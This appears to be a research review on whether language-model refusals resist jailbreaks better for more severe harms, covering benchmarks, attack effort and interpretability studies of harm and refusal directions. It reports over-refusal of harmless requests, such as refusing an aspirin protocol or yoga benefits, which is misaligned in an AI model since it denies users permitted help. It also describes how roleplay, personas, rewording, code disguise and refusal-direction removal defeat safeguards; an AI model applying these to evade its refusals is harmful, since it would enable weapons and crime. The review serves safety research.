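The difference would not have shown under the default condition, where the attack succeeded on only eight of the 520 requests. With a system prompt describing a conscientious person, it succeeded on 54%. Comparing categories requires an attack that succeeds on some requests and fails on others, because the effect of severity can't be measured when a model blocks nearly everything or nothing.

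The judge was strict, which could have contributed to the result. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success, meaning the answer fully violated the guidelines and covered the whole task. A partial answer about terrorism therefore counted as blocked. In a check against human labels on 100 answers, the judge missed 13.2% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of failures, but the researchers didn't break these errors down by category.

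*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives a more current picture because it includes closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It tested 26 open and closed models with 500 jailbreak prompts that human testers at the company Scale AI wrote. The prompts cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains specific harmful content. The risk score is the average percentage of these questions that a panel of three judge models answers "yes".

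| Model | Weapons | Political violence and terrorism | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.4 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
| o3 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 45.2 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.8 | 47.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

Seventeen of the 26 models had a lower risk score for weapons than for crime, eight had a higher one, and one had the same score for both. The pattern depended heavily on the developer. All seven Claude models and all four of OpenAI's reasoning models had lower scores for weapons. All four Llama models had higher ones, although the difference was usually small. Among the seven open-weight models, only DeepSeek R1 had a lower score for weapons, by less than two points.

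The pattern looks more like the result of some companies' deliberate efforts to protect against weapons misuse than of a general tendency for models to resist jailbreaks better as requests become more severe. A general tendency should appear more consistently across developers. The two Claude 4 models also support this reading, since Claude Opus 4 had a higher risk score than Claude Sonnet 4 for crime but a much lower one for weapons. Greater sensitivity to harm in general would probably have lowered both scores, while extra refusal training on weapons, or a classifier that screens for them, would lower only the weapons score. The benchmark can't distinguish between the training and the classifier because it tests whole systems from the outside.

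*FORTRESS* also pairs each jailbreak prompt with a harmless request on a related topic, such as a lab protocol for making aspirin. These pairs help show whether a model recognises harm or avoids the whole subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest weapons score of any model (11.0), but it refused 27.8% of the harmless requests paired with weapons prompts, compared with 12.8% of those paired with crime prompts. Some of its robustness therefore came from refusing too much. Claude Opus 4 refused only 2.6% of the harmless weapons requests and 2.2% of the harmless crime requests, so avoiding the subject can't explain its low weapons score. However, aspirin is an easy case, and a model that helps with it might still refuse legitimate research on dangerous pathogens.

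An average risk score of 15 could mean that 15% of answers met every question and the rest met none, or that most answers contained one harmful detail, so the scores can't be read as attack success rates. The difference is important for weapons, where one complete answer could matter more than many fragments. Knight and colleagues also didn't send the same requests without jailbreaks, so their results can't show how much protection the jailbreaks removed.

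The way the testers wrote the prompts may also have hidden differences in how hard each harm category was to jailbreak. They tried prompts on several companies' models and revised them until one worked. If weapons prompts took 50 attempts and fraud prompts took five, the finished prompts could still look equally effective in the benchmark. The number of attempts or amount of computation needed in each category would show this difference, but *FORTRESS* reports only how well the finished prompts work.

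### Why rankings of categories conflict

Results from other benchmarks differ on which categories are easiest to break, and sometimes results within one benchmark seem inconsistent. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 630 questions about 76 types of crime and tested 16 models with up to 10 attacks. They drew the crimes mostly from California law and grouped them by whether the victim was a person, property, society or an animal. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (useless to an attacker) to 5 (highly detailed and harmful).

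According to the paper's abstract, models are more vulnerable to requests for harm to society than to requests for harm to individuals. In the detailed results, however, Gemini models were usually weakest on crimes against property. The most vulnerable open-weight models did worst on crimes against people and property, and most models scored lower on crimes against society. Any general ranking of the four groups would therefore depend on which models it included.

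Under the strongest attacks, in which an automated attacker could revise its prompt repeatedly, the Gemini and GPT models scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for all four groups of crime, with one exception at 4.2. As with the strongest attacks on Vicuna, these scores are too close to the maximum to show whether severity still has an effect.

Even a reliable ranking of these groups would not rank harms by severity. Crimes against society range from genocide and treason to illegal lotteries and betting on horse races, and crimes against people range from homicide to bullying. A high average for either group could come almost entirely from its mildest questions.

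The 76 individual types are more specific, but some contain very few questions. Genocide and war crimes often appear among the types with the highest scores, alongside conspiracy and embezzlement. This is weak evidence that severity offers no protection, because genocide and war crimes have only two questions between them, while embezzlement has 10, and small groups reach the top of a list more easily by chance. If every answer independently had a 30% chance of scoring 5, a type with two questions would have a 9% chance of a perfect average, compared with less than one in 100,000 for a type with 10.

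Results for large groups can also mislead if the questions are nearly identical. Tseng and colleagues found 24 questions about bombs in AdvBench, many of which differed by only a word or two. The 162 requests about malicious software in the Llama 2 experiment also come from AdvBench. If many of them are near-duplicates too, an attack that succeeds on one is more likely to succeed on the others, and the result for that category is less certain than it would be with 162 distinct requests.

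In *LJ-Bench*, models usually gave more harmful answers about three types of crime that earlier benchmarks had omitted than about the types those benchmarks covered. This may be because developers trained their models on topics in public tests, which would make the models more robust on those topics regardless of severity. But three types are too few to establish this, and the new questions may differ from the old ones in other ways.

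Results from papers that introduce new attacks conflict even more sharply. In one, requests about biological and chemical weapons were harder to jailbreak than requests about cyberattacks. In another, chemical and biological requests were among the easiest on HarmBench, a widely used set of about 500 harmful requests.

Both results could be correct if the papers tested different systems. A system with a classifier for biology and chemistry may resist those requests better than cyber requests, while an open-weight model with no classifier may show no difference or the opposite one. The ranking also varies by system in the *FORTRESS* results, where the order of weapons and crime changes from one developer to another.

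Two benchmarks could also rank harm categories in opposite orders, even on the same model, if their mixes of mild and grave requests differ. For example, a model under attack might give unsafe answers to 40% of mild requests and 10% of grave ones, whatever the topic. If 80% of a benchmark's cyber requests are mild and 80% of its chemical and biological requests are grave, the unsafe rates are 34% for cyber and 16% for chemical and biological. A second benchmark with the opposite mix gives 16% for cyber and 34% for chemical and biological, even though severity has the same effect in both. Dual-use requests create a similar problem, which is why some datasets, such as ClearHarm, are meant to include only requests with no plausible innocent purpose.

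Judging is another source of conflict, because code is often easier to check than chemistry. A lenient judge could make chemical requests look easy to jailbreak, while one that requires correct and usable instructions could make them look hard. Judges also disagree about whether some requests are harmful. In one *LJ-Bench* example, three judge models gave scores of 1, 3 and 4 to the same answer about how to make a dating profile without revealing one's identity.

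The MLCommons benchmark avoids some of these problems because it uses the same models, attacks and judge for every category. But it does not grade its weapons requests by severity, so its 17.85% could be an average of mild requests that often succeed and severe ones that rarely do, or the reverse.

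## How much effort it takes to break a refusal

A benchmark that allows many attempts can give the same score to a refusal that breaks immediately and one that takes a week to break. If refusals of requests for more serious harm take longer to break, robustness rises with severity, but the benchmark doesn't show it. Researchers have tried to capture these differences by measuring effort in attempts, computation, experts' working hours and money.

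### What a fixed number of attempts hides

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

success within *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table applies this to a mild request that breaks 1% of the time and a grave one that breaks 0.1% of the time.

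| Attempts | Mild request (*p* = 1%) | Grave request (*p* = 0.1%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 54 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 37 |
| 5,000 | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.7 |

The chance of success per attempt differs tenfold in every row, but the measured difference depends almost entirely on the number of attempts. A test that made one attempt at each of 50 requests of each kind would more likely than not record no successes. The difference peaks at about 70 percentage points near 255 attempts and has almost disappeared by 5,000.

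The number of attempts needed to reach a given chance of success is a steadier measure. An attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success on the mild request and 693 on the grave one. The ratio stays at about ten whatever chance of success is chosen.

These estimates assume that attempts are independent and that requests in a group are equally hard to break, and neither is quite true. Suppose the 0.1% average for grave requests came from one request in ten that broke on 1% of attempts and nine that never broke. After 1,000 attempts, only 10% of the grave requests would have broken, rather than the 63% expected if all were equally hard. Difficulty seems to depend partly on the request, since rankings of requests by difficulty correlate at about 0.6 to 0.8 across most models.

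Attempts also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on later attempts than the formula predicts. An attacker who keeps repeating a trick the model resists will do worse, and so will one whose account the company closes.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe answers, it will mark 39% of requests as broken after 100 attempts and 99% after 1,000, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. With many attempts, mild and grave requests could therefore look equally easy to break because of judging errors alone.

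### Effort measured in computation

Counting attempts treats them all as equally expensive, although some attacks need far more computation per attempt than others. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations instead, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. When a model processes text, the number of operations is roughly

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of words it reads and writes. The researchers add up the operations for the model under attack, for any model that helps write the attack, and for the judge.

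They summarise the results in two ways. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation spent per request by the point where at least half of the attacks have succeeded. If the attacks never reach half within the allowed attempts, the value is infinite. Average efficiency is how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation over the whole budget, so a higher value means a model that is cheaper to exploit. (The printed formula divides the area under the curve of risk against computation by the total computation, which would give a plain average risk. The published values are per trillion operations, so they must include a further division by computation.)

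The study covered ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers used three kinds of automated attack, with up to ten attempts per request, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. They took 200 requests in six categories from HarmBench and 100 requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench.

Several results show that testing with a fixed number of attempts can mislead. On one model without safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten attempts, but the least efficient attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the most efficient to reach 50% risk. In another comparison, a safety-trained model was easier to break than the original version with little effort but harder with more, so which model looked safer depended on how much effort the test allowed.

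Attacks developed on one model and reused on another succeeded quickly on some requests, but their success rate had leveled off at 15% by the tenth attempt. More attempts would probably have added little, although 15% after ten attempts would imply 80% after 100 if attempts were independent.

Computation is less useful for comparing models of different sizes. The most computationally intensive attack took 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. But each step takes roughly 15 times as much computation on the larger model, so most of the increase reflects its size rather than stronger refusals. Comparing harm categories within a single model avoids this problem.

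Ehghaghi and colleagues made that comparison for two versions of one model, Qwen3-4B, using only the attack that needs the least compute, which draws on a stock of prompt templates. In the version given extra safety reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards safe answers, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between categories, with cybercrime at the low end and harassment at the high end. If anything, the more severe harm took less effort to elicit, since cybercrime can do far more damage than most harassment.

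The extra training made the model somewhat harder to exploit overall, reducing the average efficiency of attacks from 22.1 to 16.0 (in thousandths of risk per trillion operations). The largest improvements were for harassment, misinformation and general harm, while cybercrime and illegal activities took less computation to exploit than before. The paper's main text also lists chemical and biological requests as easier to exploit, but a figure caption lists misinformation in their place, even though the text puts misinformation among the largest improvements. It is therefore uncertain whether chemical and biological requests, the gravest category, became easier to exploit. That category also includes illegal drugs, so it would not be a clean measure of catastrophic misuse.

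Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that uneven training data explains the pattern. Errors by the judge could also have contributed. The judge was a small model that read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, and the attack stopped as soon as it labeled one unsafe. If it wrongly flagged safe answers more often on alarming topics, those topics would appear to take less effort to exploit. In one of the paper's examples, repeated rewriting turned a request about pirated downloads into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge still scored the harmless answer as unsafe.

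The effort is also small in absolute terms. A full run of the template attack on 200 requests took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. A fivefold difference on that scale wouldn't deter anyone, though it may help show how training affects different topics.

### Effort measured in expert time

Attacks on a well-defended commercial system are more likely to be limited by a shortage of people who can find new jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. This is a much higher standard than getting one harmful answer.

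In December 2025, the institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to break, with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new one.

The topic was equally grave in both tests, so severity can't explain the roughly 40-fold difference. Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its group of test attackers), describes a similar spread between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. These differences are about as large as the one between topics on a single model, where biological requests took about five hours and other harmful requests about ten minutes.

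The institute, like Davies, credits investment by companies. They have added safety training and classifiers that monitor conversations, and they fix known jailbreaks faster. Some of these defences cover only one kind of misuse, and companies choose which systems get the strongest protection. The institute found that coverage can be uneven even within one category of misuse, where some malicious requests got an answer without a jailbreak.

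A 40-fold improvement in robustness is unlikely to come from more capable models better understanding what is at stake. Davies recalls that some people expected capability to help in this way when he entered the field. If it were the main cause, robustness should rise steeply with capability. But in data from a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The competition covered a range of harms, so this result doesn't rule out a stronger link for the gravest requests.

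Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and chance could affect it greatly. Suppose each time came from a single search, and the chance of finding a jailbreak stayed constant throughout. The times for two equally robust systems would then differ at least 40-fold in about 5% of comparisons, and at least 30-fold in about 6%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the institute's results, but the true ratios could be much smaller or larger than the measured ones. The experts also improve with practice, so comparisons over time may understate how much the defences have improved.

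The hours also measure a different kind of effort from the attempts in the table, because these jailbreaks are universal. An attacker does the work once and can then make many requests. If somebody publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the company fixes it, which is why the first system took only 10 minutes. Seven hours is not much for a skilled group planning a serious attack, although the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

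The UK AI Security Institute has published less on this in 2026. Up to late November, its red-team blog had one post about jailbreaks that year, in February, when the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could make expert hours a less useful measure of effort, because computers would do much of the work instead of people.

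The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the earlier times for biological requests and far above the ten minutes that other harmful requests took on the model Davies described. The systems differ, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend, but the longer time would make sense if developers had started to invest in protecting against cyber misuse as well.

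The same article describes how the team sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system until it gave instructions for making a lethal mixture. Even a very reliable refusal may offer little protection against so many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the refusal, an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

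### The price of a jailbreak

Estimating the cost of an attack in dollars combines labour and computation into one figure. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

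All four models faced requests on the same grave topics, yet the weakest could be broken for a few hundred dollars, while no attack on the strongest succeeded. This range fits the institute's explanation, that protection depends on what each company has built, better than it fits an explanation based on severity alone, which should have produced more similar results.

A model can refuse almost all plain requests and still take little effort to break. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of plain requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but on up to 99.4% with a single reusable jailbreak.

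### Cisco's five-turn result

A result reported in July 2026 seems to contradict the idea that refusals of biological requests take hours to break. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* summarises a Wall Street Journal story about researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, who obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. The article also gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline puts the 88% next to the bioweapons claim.

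The 88% almost certainly isn't a result for biological weapons. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's own report from May, gives a range of 7.89% to 88.30% for 15 models from the same five companies. Those rates cover all the harms tested, including murder, illegal logging and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The report gives no result specifically for biological weapons.

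The top figure also comes from a single configuration, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the rate fell to 43.47%. The rate was 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Conley and Chang tested base models, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add. Their results are weak evidence about how well a complete system protects against biological misuse, because much of that protection can come from separate classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if it was labelled in an existing Cisco dataset as meeting the attacker's objective. They don't explain how much of the labelling was automated, and they didn't measure whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

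The results by category don't show a clear relationship with severity either. Attacks succeeded in 46 of 75 cases for murder (61%) but in only two of 54 for bomb threats (4%). Forest exploitation (51%) and branded content (48%) fell between them. Most categories had only five attacks per model, and the researchers deliberately included difficult prompts for violent topics, so murder may rank high because of the prompts they chose.

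Conley and Chang also compare attacks over several turns with single prompts, and the gap is often large. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, from 2.74% to 24.68%. But all three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates over several turns, by 26 to 35 percentage points. An attacker with several turns could always just send the successful single prompt, so extra turns can't make a refusal of the same request harder to break. The two tests must therefore also have differed in their requests or methods, so the changes in the rates don't show the effect of persistence alone.

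Cisco also has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells AI Defense, which Cisco's *Securing Your AI Installs Using AI Defense* (2025) promotes as a way to secure companies' AI applications. Evidence that models are unsafe without additional protection helps sell it. That is a reason to want enough detail about the July test for others to check it, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

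The available account of Cisco's test doesn't include a separate success rate for biological questions, the number of conversations that failed, or enough information to establish how dangerous the answers were. The Next Web reports that experts found some biological answers "dangerously accurate", but those answers came from real users' conversations with ChatGPT, not from Cisco's test.

Five turns and seven hours measure different things and could even describe the same system. Five turns is the length of a successful conversation, which might have followed hundreds of failures, whereas the institute's seven hours include the search for a jailbreak. The institute also required accurate answers across many requests, while a single revealing answer may have been enough for Cisco. Amy Chang, a co-author of the May report, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a user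 who is persistent enough. The formula for repeated attempts leads to the same conclusion for any refusal with even a small, constant chance of failing. Cisco would need to report how many conversations each kind of request took, including the failures, to show whether severe requests take more persistence than mild ones.

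## What happens inside the model when severity rises

Success rates and hours of effort show how often refusals fail and how hard it is to make them fail, but not why they fail. A model might refuse severe requests more reliably because its internal calculations represent them as worse than mild ones. A jailbreak could then work by hiding the harm from the model, or by stopping the model from refusing even though it has detected the harm. Researchers can test these explanations on open-weight models, because anyone can record and change those models' internal calculations.

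### How researchers read and alter internal states

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation and treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Prompts that have something in common often produce activations that lie close together.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from two labelled groups, such as harmful and harmless requests. If it sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about the difference. One way to build a probe is to average the activations in each group and subtract:

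direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

Researchers can measure how far any prompt lies along this direction. They can also add the direction to a model's activations, or remove it by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. Both interventions change the model's calculations, so they test whether the direction affects the answer.

Another test copies activations from one prompt into a closely matched one. If copying them from a harmless request into a harmful one makes the refusal disappear, the refusal depended on something that the copying changed. Researchers can narrow down what it was by copying only the part of the activations that lies along chosen directions.

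### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied the subtraction method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each model one direction that largely controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

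This refusal direction doesn't control every model equally well. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the results of removing it from three newer models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

It was also unclear whether the direction separating harmful from harmless requests represented harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sought to distinguish harm from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

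At the last token of the user's request, the model's activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. A few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's message, they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions from these two positions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

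To show that the directions also have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harm direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A reader of their online post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that "No" is an answer and not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may simply trigger words with a refusing meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harm direction than about the refusal direction.

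The harm direction had a weaker effect when Reblitz-Richardson repeated the experiment on other models. It reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B. It initially reversed 23% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B, but none in a more careful test that compared it with random directions of the same strength.

Zhao and colleagues also report that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. If so, a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal could work on requests about both fraud and weapons, which may help explain why universal jailbreaks exist.

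### Does the signal grow with severity?

In *Expected Harm*, Chen and colleagues probed Llama 3.2 3B to see whether its internal signal follows the severity of a request or the difficulty of carrying it out, which they call "execution cost". They trained the probe on harmful benchmark prompts labelled "refuse" and safe prompts from real chats labelled "comply", and its accuracy peaked at 93.7%. They applied it to prompts at five levels of severity and five levels of execution cost. The table shows the share the probe classified as "refuse" at the model's final layer.

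| Level | By severity | By execution cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 73.6% | 57.1% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 81.0% |

The share rises steeply with severity up to level 3 and then levels off. With 125 prompts at each severity level, the differences between levels 3, 4 and 5 could easily be due to chance. Level 3 already includes help with chemical and biological weapons, so the probe separates petty harm from serious harm but does not distinguish serious harm from threats to civilisation.

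The share doesn't rise or fall steadily with how hard an act is to carry out, since it is high for both the easiest and the hardest acts. The high share at level 5 may come from severity, because harder acts tend to be more severe.

The size of the severity effect depends on the layer. One layer earlier, the probe classified 40.8% of level 1 prompts and 86.4% of level 5 prompts as "refuse", so the difference was about 46 percentage points instead of 68.

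The probe may also not measure refusal. Its labels were based on the type of prompt, not the model's response, so it may have learned to detect harm instead. It may even have learned to detect style, because benchmark prompts and real chats are written differently. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Requests for severe harm probably contain more alarming words, which could account for part of the rise.

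Even an accurate probe can't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that severity drives the model's refusals. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property of interest, and that later layers may never use the information it finds.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured this problem in a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researchers broke the probe's direction into smaller features and switched some of them off. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time. Switching off the features that best matched the probe changed it only about a third as often. To show that severity causes refusal, Chen and colleagues would have to alter the severity signal and see whether Llama's refusals changed.

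### What refusal depends on

Reblitz-Richardson did alter internal states, but to find out what kind of moral information refusal depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status. One example pairs a request for help embezzling an employer's funds with a request for help managing them honestly.

Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to its partner, which shifted two internal signals, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. He then restricted the copy to a few directions that separate moral from neutral text, and calculated how much of the original shift remained.

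| Moral directions copied | Share of the shift in moral judgement | Share of the shift in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content kept shifting OLMo's moral judgement further, but refusal stopped at about a quarter of its full shift. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the full shift in refusal. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, and not on most of the information the model uses to judge right and wrong.

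The ceiling of about 25% applies to how much moral content can move the refusal signal, not to how often the model refuses. It is also less certain than it appears in the table. A direct comparison of the two signals gave a difference of 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs.

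The same study includes a severity ladder with five levels of intent, worded as similarly as possible. Its examples run from planning a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. From the lowest level to the highest, OLMo refused 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% of the requests with harmful intent. It refused none of the harmless versions.

These percentages probably represent very few requests. The paper elsewhere mentions 30 pairs from the ladder, or six per level, so 17% is likely one refusal in six. The 95% confidence interval for one in six runs from about 3% to 56%. Money laundering is also a serious crime but far from catastrophic, so the ladder provides no evidence about requests involving weapons.

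OLMo refused much more often elsewhere in the study, rejecting about 60% of an ordinary set of harmful requests. The ladder's matched wording may explain the difference. If OLMo's refusals depend on obvious signs of harm, they should become rare when a harmful request is worded much like a harmless one. That would support the view that models which appear sensitive to severity are partly responding to how recognisable the harm is.

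Other models in the study did not have this weakness. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine of ten requests with harmful intent, and refusals by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B also followed intent. In Llama, moral content reproduced 85% of the shift in refusal, close to the 79% it reproduced for moral judgement. The harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the shift in refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals seemed to depend on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to determine how much more.

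Reblitz-Richardson argues that a model whose refusals depend on a narrow harm signal should respond weakly to intent, as OLMo does. GPT-OSS complicates this argument because its refusal direction also aligned much more closely with harm than with other moral content, yet it refused on the basis of intent. The evidence about GPT-OSS is only correlational, because the study did not swap activations in that model. Still, it suggests that a narrow harm signal can be enough for refusals based on intent if the model detects harmful intent well.

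### Two ways a jailbreak could work

Researchers often call the strength of a model's internal harm signal "perceived harm". One hypothesis is that a jailbreak lowers perceived harm, so the model treats a dangerous request as harmless. The other is that perceived harm stays high but no longer leads to refusal.

A simple model shows what each hypothesis predicts for grave requests. Suppose that

refusal signal = strength of link × perceived harm,

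and that the model refuses whenever the refusal signal is at least 1. Perceived harm is 2 for a mild request and 6 for a grave one, and the link has a strength of 1 before any attack.

| Attack | Refusal signal, mild | Refusal signal, grave | What the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | Both |
| Lowers perceived harm by 3 (to no less than 0) | 0 | 3 | Grave only |
| Removes all perceived harm | 0 | 0 | Neither |
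| Weakens the link to 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Grave only |
| Weakens the link to 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Neither |

Severity protects against a moderate attack of either kind, but not against a strong enough one. Both hypotheses are therefore compatible with the way harm categories converge under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. The protection also requires perceived harm to keep rising with severity. If perceived harm levels off, as it appeared to in Chen and colleagues' probe, catastrophic requests would be no harder to jailbreak than serious ones.

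The hypotheses differ on whether a harm signal remains inside the model after a successful jailbreak. If the attack weakens the link between that signal and refusal, the signal should still be present, and still be stronger for more severe requests, so developers could use it to detect the attack. If the attack hides the harm from the model, developers would have little to detect until the model starts to answer.

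### Roleplay leaves the harm signal in place

The most detailed evidence for a weakened link comes from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They tested four open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. They placed both in four roleplay settings, which cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 41–99%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 10% or less.

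They then compared the harm signal with and without roleplay at two points, the request itself and the tokens just before the answer. A score of 1 means roleplay left the difference between harmful and harmless requests at full strength, and a score near 0 means little of it remained. For AdvBench requests where roleplay reversed a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the model still refused despite the roleplay, the score just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

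So a model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal has failed. In the scores, roleplay also weakened the later signal a great deal even when the model refused, so a modest difference in the remaining signal may determine whether the model refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped requests by whether the refusal survived, not by severity. If the surviving refusals were mostly of severe requests, that would be good evidence that severity helps refusals survive.

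When the researchers restored the missing internal signal at the start of the answer, refusal returned to 100% in some settings. When they removed the signal from plain requests, the model stopped refusing as many as 96.8% of them. Both figures are likely to be optimistic because they come from the most effective settings, and the researchers tested the changes on the same requests they had used to calculate them.

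In a stricter test on held-out requests, the researchers replaced the outputs of three small components in Llama-3.1-8B with the outputs recorded when part of the roleplay was absent. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing randomly chosen components did not have the same effect.

Reversing the internal effect of the roleplay scenario increased refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The reversal evidently made the models more likely to refuse in general, and did not just restore the link between harm and refusal.

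The comparison is also flawed because the plain prompts for Llama and Qwen included a standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Gemma's prompts had no such message in either condition and its scores followed the same pattern (about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer).

### Some attacks also lower perceived harm

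Other attacks do seem to hide the harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models it tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in another older model, MPT 7B. But the types of jailbreak that lowered the signal most were not the most successful, so lower perceived harm can't fully explain why jailbreaks work.

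Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found that each left a different pattern:

- Giving the model a persona left the harm signal high but suppressed the refusal signal, as in the roleplay study.
- Rewording the request lowered the harm signal, but the refusal signal stayed active.
- Disguising the request as code suppressed both, so that it looked much like a harmless prompt.

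The persona result supports the weakened-link hypothesis, and the code result supports the hypothesis of lower perceived harm. The rewording result fits neither well, since a model with an active refusal signal should have refused. The measured refusal direction may not capture everything that determines whether these models refuse. That would also explain why removing it only halved Llama's refusals in Reblitz-Richardson's test.

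The harm signal returned as the models wrote their answers, strongly after the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly after the code attack. By then the models had begun to comply. This late signal could help defences such as circuit breaker training, which disrupts a model's internal states when it begins to produce harmful content.

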